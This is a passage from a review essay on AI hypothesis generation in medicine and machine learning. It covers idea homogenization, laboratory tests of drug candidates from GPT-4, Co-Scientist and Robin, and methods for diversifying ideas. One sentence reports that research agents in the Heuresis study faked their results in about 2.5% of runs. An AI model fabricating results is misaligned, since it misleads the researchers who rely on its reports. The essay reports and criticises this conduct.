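from the center. If c is 0.5, that is 0.23. An idea that blends all five seeds equally would lie at about 0, although it copies none of them. A short distance can therefore mean that an idea combines the seed papers, and combinations are sometimes what a researcher wants. The same geometry affects breadth, because ideas that each blend several papers will tend to be closer together than the papers themselves.

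Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that models tend to combine the studies they are given. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and used a language model to identify four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed their own ideas. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories of motivation and seven of method.

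| Measure | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify earlier work | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Spread over the seven motivations | 0.93 | 0.55 to 0.76 |

The spread is a normalized entropy, which is 1 when ideas are divided evenly among the seven categories and 0 when they all fall into one. Human papers used nearly the full range of motivations, while about half or more of each model's ideas shared a single motivation.

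This is a closer comparison than Tang and Yang's, because it matches each human paper with AI ideas based on the same earlier work. But the match is imperfect, since the human authors had surely read more than eight abstracts. The prompt also told the models to find gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that connect them. Chen and colleagues did not test the models without papers either.

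Swanson's hypothesis also connected separate work, but the models received papers that were already closely related, so connecting them was a much smaller step.

With the results from Wang and colleagues included, there is fairly strong evidence that a fixed set of papers narrows a model's ideas in machine learning. In medicine, the evidence shows that AI ideas are somewhat narrower than human papers, but not how much of the difference is due to the supplied papers.

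### Similar ideas from different models

A narrow range of ideas matters more when many researchers use the same tools. In a small test reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, eight of whom worked on medical AI. Four of the 24 received a suggestion that repeated someone else's.

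Switching to another company's model may not widen the range of ideas much. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) had models choose genes for CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to see which ones affect a cell. Over 20 screens, models from different families chose similar mixes of genes. Most of the models favored genes involved in processing RNA and proteins and chose relatively few involved in development. This shared preference may be partly justified, because cells depend heavily on RNA and protein processing, but genes that every model passes over will get less attention.

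Evidence from biomedical researchers is more encouraging. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 preprints, 68% in biology and 20% in medicine. They extracted the unsolved puzzle and its background from each paper, removed passages that gave away the hypothesis, and had 26 models propose their own hypotheses.

Hypotheses from models without reasoning were the most alike. Those from reasoning models were about as diverse as the authors' hypotheses, with no significant difference. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning slightly reduced diversity in machine learning, because Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses from many models about one puzzle, whereas Wang and colleagues measured variety among ideas from one model at a time. The puzzle also came from a human author, so the models had to vary only the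 answer, not the question.

The models still rarely proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where an author had proposed this, none of the models did. Agents that searched the web rarely did either. Bao and colleagues suggest that the bias against publishing negative results has carried over into the models' training data.

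A hypothesis can be that a treatment does not work, for example that fish oil does not help Raynaud's patients whose attacks accompany another disease. The Albany trial found this, and it is useful to a doctor deciding whom to treat. A system that almost never proposes such hypotheses will produce a narrower set than its embedding distances suggest, because embeddings place "fish oil helps" and "fish oil does not help" close together.

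### When human scientists use AI

Scientists who use AI in their research also seem to cover a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including about 24 million in medicine. A language model trained to identify papers that used AI found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

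In each field, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and converted them into embeddings. They defined each group's *knowledge extent* as the distance from its center to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were focusing on popular results without building on each other's work. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, because those who did published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations.

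These results provide little evidence about systems that read papers and propose hypotheses, because most of the AI papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in data. Hao and colleagues link the narrowing to the availability of data, since AI is easiest to use on subjects that already have plenty of it. A rare disease with 40 known patients, for example, provides little data for training a program.

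The comparison may also overstate the narrowing. Unlike the other papers, the AI papers all share a type of method, and any group of papers chosen for a shared method, such as brain scanning, would probably cover a narrower range than a random sample of its field. The measured extent also depends on the single farthest paper in each group, although a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread, also indicated narrowing. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences.

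The literature as a whole shows much less change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers published from 2015 to 2025, about half of them in health and the life sciences. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike, especially after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and authors' contributions. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, diversity was more stable. Computer science papers did become more alike, but the trend began well before ChatGPT.

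The two studies are compatible. If fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, a narrower range of ideas among those papers will barely affect the range across all papers. Bekkerman and colleagues also looked only at what researchers published, so they could not detect ideas that researchers considered and dropped after using a language model.

AI can widen research when it supplies evidence that did not exist before. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before then with proteins that already had one. Basic research on those without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to the others, which shifted attention toward less-studied proteins. Early drug development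 has not grown in the same way so far.

AI also produced new constructions in mathematics in 2026, so narrow sets of ideas do not reflect a general limit on its originality. No program can check whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's the way Lean can check a formal mathematical proof.

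## What laboratory tests of AI hypotheses show

Several teams have tested AI hypotheses in the laboratory on cancer cells, miniature livers grown from human cells, and bacteria. These are early tests, and a drug that works in a dish often fails in patients. The systems also differ in how much they read before proposing hypotheses, and one of them, GPT-4, read no papers.

### Drug pairs from GPT-4

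In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would kill MCF7, a standard line of breast cancer cells, without harming a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They wanted cheap drugs, preferably approved in the US, with at least one in each pair that was not a cancer drug. GPT-4 had no search tool, so its proposals came from what it had learned in training.

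The team tested all 12 pairs that GPT-4 proposed and gave each a highest single agent (HSA) score, which measures how much better two drugs work together than the more effective one works alone. If one drug cuts growth by 30%, the other by 20%, and the two together by 35%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The score averages this excess over the doses tested.

HSA is a lenient measure of synergy. If one drug cuts growth by 30% and another by 20%, and they act independently, together they should cut it by 44%, because the second drug stops 20% of the 70% that remains. Under HSA, the extra 14 points would count as synergy, although neither drug helps the other.

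GPT-4 also chose two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs as positive controls. Three of its 12 new pairs scored higher than both.

| Pair | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole (fungal infections) and atenolol (high blood pressure) | 4.83 | Not repeated |
| Simvastatin (high cholesterol) and disulfiram (alcoholism) | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole (blood thinner) and mebendazole (parasites) | 2.49 | 1.10 |
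| Control: doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | 1.02 | Not repeated |
| Control: fulvestrant and palbociclib | −2.59 | Not repeated |

The third pair scored about 1.5 points above the better control and then lost about 1.4 when the team repeated the test, so its lead may be noise. Nine of the 12 pairs scored higher than fulvestrant and palbociclib, which doctors commonly use against breast cancer. This gives reason to doubt the score as a guide to treatment. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the controls themselves might have been wiser.

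The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores (1.81, 1.53 and 0.56), and the other scored −2.49. This was a weaker test than the first round because it included no control pairs. Three of the four new pairs contained disulfiram, the drug most toxic to the cancer cells in the first round. When the researchers asked for a third set, GPT-4 suggested a pair that had already failed in the first round.

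The researchers found none of the 12 original pairs in the cancer literature, although other teams had tested several of the drugs individually on MCF7 cells. Gemini and PubMedGPT, a model specialized in medicine, tended to choose the same drugs but paired them differently.

Some of the reasons GPT-4 gave for its hypotheses were wrong. It proposed that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes. The drug damages fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make, and GPT-4's answer included this fact when the researchers asked. Yet itraconazole was one of the two drugs in the highest-scoring pair. Another proposal relied on cimetidine reducing stomach acid, which cannot affect cells in a dish. As in the fish oil trial, a good result does not confirm the reasoning behind the hypothesis.

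### How Co-Scientist searches, debates and ranks

Google's Co-Scientist does search the literature. It is a set of agents that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built on the Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents then work in a loop:

1. The Generation agent searches the web, reads and summarizes articles, and writes hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts.
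2. The Reflection agent discards obviously weak hypotheses without searching, then reviews the rest with a full literature search. It splits each one into assumptions and checks them separately.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. Top-ranked ones go through a simulated debate of several turns, and the others get a single comparison.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying the best ones, or by finding papers to fill a weak step. The originals stay in the competition.
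5. The Meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

The rankings use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the usual version of the system, a hypothesis rated A has this expected result against one rated B:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

After the match,

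new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 32, a hypothesis rated 1,400 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1,200. It gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

Across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, Co-Scientist's best ratings rose the longer it ran. But Gemini models both wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches that set the ratings, so the rise shows only that Gemini rated the later hypotheses higher. The support from human experts was weaker. On 11 goals, they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models, and its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5. They scored it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, both higher than the other models' scores.

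The team also tested how search affects the reviews by giving the Reflection agent ideas that were already in print. The agent scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. This supports using search to recognize old ideas, but the test did not measure whether search leads to better new ones.

### Leukemia drugs

In the first laboratory test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukemia cells. The most striking result came from binimetinib, which doctors already use for melanoma. It halved the leukemia cells' survival at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while halving the survival of cells from a non-leukemia line took a much higher concentration.

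Binimetinib had already been tested against this disease. Gottweis and colleagues cite a phase II trial in which it had limited effect on patients whose leukemia had a RAS mutation and had come back or resisted treatment. They say Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as part of the first treatment and without genetic testing. The experiment could not test that difference because it showed only that the drug can stop leukemia cells in a dish. The earlier trial also shows that such a result may mean little for patients.

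The team then asked for drugs that nobody had proposed for this leukemia and that had no earlier laboratory evidence. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration that halved survival in each cell type.

| Cell line | KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

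KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a leukemia cells as against the non-leukemia cells. But it harmed the non-leukemia cells at lower concentrations than it took to harm two other leukemia cell lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, so any benefit may be limited to some types of leukemia.

KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that researchers had already studied in this leukemia, but not with this drug. Co-Scientist noted this in its review and rated the idea moderately novel. In the terms used for the Idea Novelty Checker, the purpose and much of the mechanism were known, and the drug was new.

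Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the team tested seven of them on two leukemia cell lines. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells, they reinforced each other in some combinations and interfered with each other in others.

### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz's team at Stanford asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic targets (proteins that switch genes on or off without changing the DNA) and drugs that act on them. According to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked proposals. Guan and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that two of the three types of drug reduced fibrosis in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat,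 is already approved in the US to treat a cancer.

For comparison, Peltz picked two other targets with more published support, and neither worked, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. A groundedness score would predict the opposite, but five targets are too few to establish a difference. If exactly two of the five were going to work and the choices were random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

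### How a piece of DNA spreads between bacteria

The third test used a question whose answer the researchers already knew. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head, or capsid, that holds their DNA and a tail that determines which bacteria they can enter. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own capsids but no tails. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs reach so many species without making tails. A 2025 paper by He, Patkowski and colleagues showed that the capsids take tails from unrelated phages.

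Costa's laboratory first asked Co-Scientist about conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA to each other directly. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa explained that checking the answers would have taken many months. Penadés suggested asking about cf-PICIs instead, because the team already had experimental results that it had not yet published.

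Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the capsids interact with the tails of different phages. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his work, and Google said it did not.

Co-Scientist's answer partly matched the team's findings. Penadés explained that the team had long assumed that cells release complete, infectious particles. The team's experiments showed that cells release capsids without tails, which then pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist's answer left out this step, but it suggested looking at the adapter and the connector, the two proteins that determine which tails a capsid can take.

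*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) compared Co-Scientist with seven other systems given the same background. These included Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's deep research, according to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I* on the microbial ecology blog thinkmicrobe. Unlike Co-Scientist, none of them suggested that capsids use other phages' tails. Deep research also searches the web, so access to the literature was not enough by itself. Co-Scientist ran for days and the others for minutes, so the extra computing may explain the difference. Luck may also explain it, since the comparison used a single question.

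### Whether the confirmed ideas were new

The dispute over the bacterial result is about how much of the answer Co-Scientist already had. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received Costa's research question, introduction and references. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

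The published background contained the parts of the answer. Penadés said that the team had known for years that the capsids need tails, that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, and that phages produce more tails than they use. The remaining step was to propose that one capsid could use tails from several phages. Swanson's argument about fish oil also combined known facts, but here the facts came from one field and the researchers gave the system a guide to them. Researchers who know the answer are also likely to write an introduction that leads toward it, much as the paragraphs in the *GAPMAP* tests led toward gaps their authors had already seen.

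However, the team had the same facts for years and did not take that step because of its assumption about complete particles. Seven other AI systems with the same background also missed it. The top hypothesis therefore seems to have been new relative to the published literature, although the people who asked already knew it. Costa described the result modestly in a statement quoted by Live Science, saying that AI has the potential to "synthesise all the available evidence" and direct researchers to the most important questions and experiments.

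Another hypothesis lower in the same list is a better candidate for a new idea. thinkmicrobe quotes Penadés as saying that the team had never thought of one of the other four hypotheses and is now working on it. In the interview, he said that Co-Scientist had suggested cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation and that the team had begun to test this. Nobody knew the answer when Co-Scientist proposed the idea, so the result will be a fairer test than the widely reported one.

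### Robin

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, also helps analyze the experiments that test its hypotheses. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. According to Nature Asia (2026), researchers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in developed countries. Robin identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might alter, and proposed a drug that nobody had suggested for this disease. It also proposed follow-up studies of how the drug works, and these pointed to possible new drug targets. The drug still needs animal studies and clinical trials for this use.

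Robin's Finch agent analyzed the laboratory data. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions. This is evidence that Finch interpreted the data correctly, but not that the drug will help patients. The claim that nobody had proposed the drug before depends on how thorough the search for earlier proposals was.

### Hit rates without a comparison

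The breast cancer team tested everything GPT-4 proposed in the first round, so its failures are known. The Co-Scientist tests covered only the candidates that experts picked. The table shows the success rate for each full list if all the untested candidates failed and if they all worked.

| Test | Candidates | Tested | Worked | If the rest failed | If the rest worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, breast cancer, first round | 12 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
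| Co-Scientist, leukemia, first list | 30 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 93% |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 | 13% | 93% |

The results of 3 of 12 and 3 of 5 therefore do not show that reading the literature more than doubled the success rate. The two tests used different diseases and models, and success meant beating a synergy score in one and stopping cells in the other. The oncologists also did part of the work for Co-Scientist. The 60% is imprecise, because 3 successes in 5 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

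It is also unknown how often drugs chosen without AI would have passed the same test. Stopping cancer cells in a dish is not rare. In the GPT-4 study, 12 of the 18 drugs in the first 12 pairs showed some toxicity to MCF7 cells by themselves, some only at high doses. If 20% of the drugs an oncologist might pick would stop leukemia cells, the chance of at least three successes in five random picks would be 6%. If 40% would, the chance would be 32%. Gottweis and colleagues report no test of drugs picked at random, or by oncologists who had not seen Co-Scientist's list.

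These cases show that language models can propose treatments that pass a first laboratory test, with or without a literature search, and that a system can reach a conclusion that specialists had reached but not published. They don't show how much the search contributed, because nobody ran Co-Scientist with its search turned off and tested the drugs it proposed.

An experiment could feasibly test whether access to papers helps AI agents propose drugs that work. The same agents, with the same computing budget, would write one list of drugs with access to papers and another without. Experts would choose drugs from both lists without knowing which was which, and the laboratory would test their choices alongside randomly picked drugs. If the true success rates were 60% with papers and 30% without, the laboratory would need to test about 42 drugs from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting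 the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The leukemia experiments tested eight single drugs in all.

Publishing the failures from such an experiment could also keep later systems from proposing the same drugs again. Gottweis and colleagues list Co-Scientist's lack of access to negative results among its limitations, along with its reliance on open-access papers.

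## Ways to widen the search without losing the evidence

A fixed set of papers gives a model evidence to cite, but in machine learning it also makes the model's ideas more alike. Researchers have proposed several remedies and tested most of them in machine learning or computer science. Three have had at least a small test in medicine or biochemistry: giving a model ideas from related papers, training it on chains of clinical papers, and having it read patient letters.

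### Changing the papers or their order

The simplest way to widen the search is to run a system several times with different papers. When Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues pooled machine learning ideas from ten sets of papers, the pool was usually more diverse than ideas written without papers. On the topic closest to medicine, though, the pooled ideas seemed less diverse. Pooling helps only if the sets differ. If PubMed holds 40 papers on a rare disease, ten sets of eight will overlap, using each paper twice on average.

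Reordering the papers is easy and keeps the evidence the same. The same study found that the first paper in a list had far more influence than any other. Suppose the first of eight papers gets 30% of the influence and the others get 10% each. If a system runs eight times and puts a different paper first each time, every paper averages 12.5%. Each idea would still draw most heavily on one paper, but that paper would change from run to run. The study measured the influence of each position, so it doesn't show how much rotating the order would widen a set of ideas.

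Another option is to vary the agents. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that adding agents, lengthening their exchanges and varying their personas each made ideas more diverse. More varied critics also made the final proposals more feasible. However, GPT-4 was the only judge of quality, and personas that run on one model share the same training. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that models' ideas cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this.

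### Revising an idea until it differs from earlier work

Wang, Downey and colleagues (2024), in *SCIMON*, built a system that compares its own ideas with published ones and revises them. It works in five steps:

1. The model receives a short description of a problem and a term that the idea should focus on.
2. The system retrieves "inspirations". These can be solutions to similar problems, related terms from a knowledge graph, or titles of papers cited by the paper that described the problem.
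3. The model writes an idea.
4. The system finds the 20 most similar ideas in earlier papers. If any has a cosine similarity above 0.6, the system shows it to the model and asks for something significantly different.
5. The system repeats step 4 until every earlier idea falls below 0.6.

In an invented example, the model first proposes a calcium channel blocker capsule for Raynaud's, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the closest earlier idea. The model changes the capsule to a gel for the fingers, which lowers the similarity to 0.7. It then proposes a heated glove that releases the gel. The similarity falls to 0.55, and the loop stops.

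Five people compared revised ideas with the originals for 70 problems from research on language processing. In the version that retrieved solutions to similar problems, the first revision made 88.9% of the ideas substantially different but only 55.6% more novel. Of the ideas revised a second time, 57.8% gained further novelty, and the researchers saw no drop in novelty among the rest.

Much of the added novelty came from combining popular concepts. The first revision of each idea added about 22 new terms, not counting generic words, and one of the resulting ideas was called "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". In a separate comparison, in 85% of cases people judged the idea in the original paper significantly more novel and technically detailed than the one from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

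The loop could do harm in medicine. The heated glove with gel is further from earlier work than the capsule, but it is harder to test and no more likely to help. Embeddings also place the hypothesis that a treatment does not work close to the hypothesis that it does, so the loop might push the model away from proposing the negative one.

Wang, Downey and colleagues ran a small biochemistry trial with Meditron-7B, a medical model that they trained further on PubMed papers. Two experts rated 35% of its ideas helpful without inspirations, 50% with knowledge graph terms, 60% with cited titles and 80% with solutions to similar problems. All these percentages are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 ratings per version. The trial did not report results for the revision loop.

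### Borrowing from distant fields

Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's by reading papers that never mentioned the disease. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) tested PaperGym, a system for making this kind of connection. An agent first reads papers and writes *seeds*, short summaries of a problem and the method that addressed it. The system then rewrites a new problem in the vocabulary of other fields and searches for seeds that match each version.

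For Raynaud's, such a system might rewrite "cold stops blood flow in the fingers" as a question for researchers who study how thick liquids flow. That question could match a paper on viscosity that a search for the disease would miss.

The library held 1,167 seeds from 446 papers in seven branches of machine learning, including robotics and speech. GPT-5 wrote methods for 30 problems under four conditions: no seeds, 21 seeds from the problem's own field, up to 21 seeds found by rewriting the problem for every field, and 21 random seeds from the whole library. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search for earlier papers, then chose the more novel method in each pair it compared.

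| Seeds from all fields compared with | Wins for all fields | Wins for the alternative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 60% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Seeds from the same field | 67% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Random seeds | 47% | 53% | 0.86 |

None of the differences is significant at the 5% level. Average novelty scores were also close, at 3.97 out of 5 without seeds, 4.07 with seeds from the same field, and 4.13 in both of the other conditions. The test was too small to reliably detect a modest advantage. If one method truly won 60% of comparisons, a test with 30 problems would find a significant difference less than one time in five.

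Choi and Song conclude that models benefit from seeing varied methods but don't yet make good use of the reason a particular seed was relevant. The one significant difference between targeted and random seeds was in how accurately the model listed the seeds it drew on. In 8 of the 30 problems with random seeds, it listed at least one seed it had not used, compared with 1 of 30 with targeted seeds. In medicine, this kind of error would mean citing a paper that contributed nothing to the hypothesis.

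Random papers are also a riskier source of ideas in medicine, where testing an odd combination takes far longer than it might in machine learning. The Medical AI Scientist applies computing methods to clinical problems, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how much those methods added.

### Recombining parts of papers

People also tend to think about a problem in familiar terms, which makes it harder to consider more distant concepts. *Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) calls this *fixation*. The tool it describes, which uses the Idea Novelty Checker, tries to reduce fixation by breaking papers into parts.

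The user supplies a topic and a few papers. A model summarizes each paper's purpose, mechanism and evaluation in a few words. The tool then finds related papers at increasing distances: close matches, papers on the same topic, papers from the same subarea of computer science, and papers from a different subarea. It looks for analogies between the papers and combines the purpose of one with the mechanism of another. The user can choose which parts to combine, add new ones or let the tool choose.

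A paper on Raynaud's might supply the purpose "keep blood flowing in cold fingers", and a paper on diet might supply the mechanism "make red blood cells more flexible". The combination is close to Swanson's hypothesis. Each part has a source, but whether the mechanism would work for the new purpose is still an open question.

In one study, 22 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, each used both Scideator and a simpler tool in which GPT-4o wrote ideas from the titles and abstracts of up to three papers. They rated Scideator significantly higher for supporting their creativity, especially for exploring different ideas, which they considered the most important part of generating ideas.

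These ratings describe the participants' experience and don't show that the resulting ideas were more varied or more likely to work. The simpler tool also had no access to additional papers, so Scideator's advantage could come from those papers, the recombination or both. Radensky and colleagues set Scideator up for computer science topics, and the study did not include medicine.

### Training models on how earlier ideas developed

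Another approach is to change the model through training. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the connections between published papers and the work that inspired them, using about 7,500 machine learning papers and 6,700 papers from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences.

For each paper, a language model identified five to seven earlier works that had shaped its main idea and gave each a role, such as the method that the new paper improved or the source of an idea from a different context. The model then described how the works fitted together and wrote a checklist of what a good proposal based on them should contain. The researchers asked authors whether the lists of works were right. Of the 20 who replied, 16 were satisfied, and the lists included about 94% of the works that the authors credited.

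The strongest training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Each proposal's score was the share of checklist items it met. The model being trained never saw the checklist.

The researchers tested the models on 924 papers accepted by the 2026 ICLR conference. Training raised the share of checklist items met from 10.9% to 24.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 31.1% to 54.2% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Models trained only on natural science papers also improved on the machine learning test, so some of what they learned carried over between fields.

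This training could narrow the range of ideas even as it improves them. Each checklist comes from one published paper, so a model that read the same earlier works and found a different, equally good direction would score lower than one that chose the paper's direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several target papers for each set of earlier works and measuring the diversity of the results.

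HypER, the small medical model by Vasu and colleagues, learned from similar material. Its training chains start from clinical trials in published reviews and follow later papers that built on them. Training made the model better at recognizing a broken chain, but its hypotheses did slightly worse on novelty checks that compared them with earlier papers.

| Type of chain supplied | Novel hypotheses, untrained model | Novel hypotheses, HypER |
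|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Some papers replaced | 47 of 72 | 44 of 70 |
| Broken partway, then continuing on another subject | 20 of 27 | 11 of 26 |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. The third is larger, possibly because HypER followed the sound part of the chain more closely than the untrained model did. Medical experts rated HypER's hypotheses on 15 chains at 4.22 out of 5 for feasibility and 3.21 for originality. They did not rate the untrained model's hypotheses, so these scores do not show what the training changed. Vasu and colleagues did not design HypER to favor novelty, and they suggest balancing novelty with plausibility in later versions.

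### Searching for ideas that are both good and different

A system that keeps improving its best idea can end up with many versions of it. *Quality-diversity search* tries to avoid this by keeping good ideas of different kinds. One common method, MAP-Elites, sorts ideas into the cells of a grid and keeps the best idea in each cell. If the grid sorted Raynaud's treatments by type, the search would keep the best glove even if a drug scored higher.

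*IDEAgent* (2026) introduces a system that revises each idea over several rounds and compares every new proposal with finished ideas, their earlier versions and rejected proposals. It also introduces a measure called *Yield*, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and differ enough from one another.

Suppose a system proposes fish oil (quality 7 out of 10), evening primrose oil (8), a heated glove (7) and a nerve injection (4). If the quality threshold is 6, the injection doesn't qualify. If the two oils are too similar to count separately, the largest qualifying set contains one oil and the glove, so Yield is 2. Adding nine more oils that are just as similar would not change the Yield.

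On 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system, and it produced at least one qualifying idea on eight times as many topics. The competitor therefore succeeded on at most four topics, so the large ratio partly reflects how poorly it did. Yield also depends on who or what scores the ideas' quality. *EvoGens* (2026), which describes another system, warns that automatic novelty and diversity scores do not establish that ideas are scientifically useful.

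*Heuresis* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. It compared six search strategies on three machine learning problems, with 3,222 scored runs. The strategies included a greedy search that pursues the best result so far, MAP-Elites, and two methods designed to seek out unfamiliar ideas. No idea received the top novelty rating, "Original". All but a few had more than minor similarity to earlier work, and only one of those few reached the top ten for quality.

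The search strategies could produce better ideas or more novel ones, but they did not improve on the existing trade-off between quality and novelty. The researchers also confirmed that agents had faked their results in 40 of 1,628 runs, about 2.5%. A medical system that rewards good scores would need similar checks for fabrication.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that using experimental evidence to choose the next experiment produced more varied hypotheses than a standard search. Updating the model's beliefs without changing how it chose experiments made little difference. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a simpler way to keep the search broad. Each round combines revised ideas with some original ideas that the system has not yet tried, starting with the most novel.

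In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) found that more varied ideas can also lead to better results for machine learning agents, including in an experiment that deliberately changed that variety. But those agents can test many ideas by running code. A hospital cannot run thousands of trials to fill every cell of a grid, so a medical version would have to rely on predicted quality until laboratory results arrived.

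### Using patient data as a second source

Medical records can contain patterns that no paper has reported. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (May, Greß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could find hypotheses in letters that two other language models had written about fictional patients with advanced lung cancer. The researchers gave Gemini 80 or 160 letters at a time and asked for one new, clinically relevant hypothesis per run. Gemini produced five hypotheses from 80 letters and five from 160, and an oncologist rated them.

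| Rating | 80 letters | 160 letters |
|---|---|---|
| The letters fully supported the reasons given | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The letters partly supported the reasons given | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The letters did not support the reasons given | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Highly novel | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The two highly novel hypotheses had the lowest ratings for biological plausibility. One was that, among patients with a KRAS mutation who received immunotherapy, those who also had a mutation in the STK11 gene were more likely to develop severe bowel inflammation. The letters supported this, but language models wrote them, so they are not evidence about real patients.

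Real records would also contain patterns that arise by chance. The researchers built each letter around 14 variables, such as age, mutations and treatment. Those make 91 possible pairs, and if none were related, about five would still look related at the usual 5% significance level. A model that reports the most striking pattern may well choose one of these. Records also reflect who received which treatment. Patients with Raynaud's who eat a lot of fish might have fewer attacks because they also smoke less.

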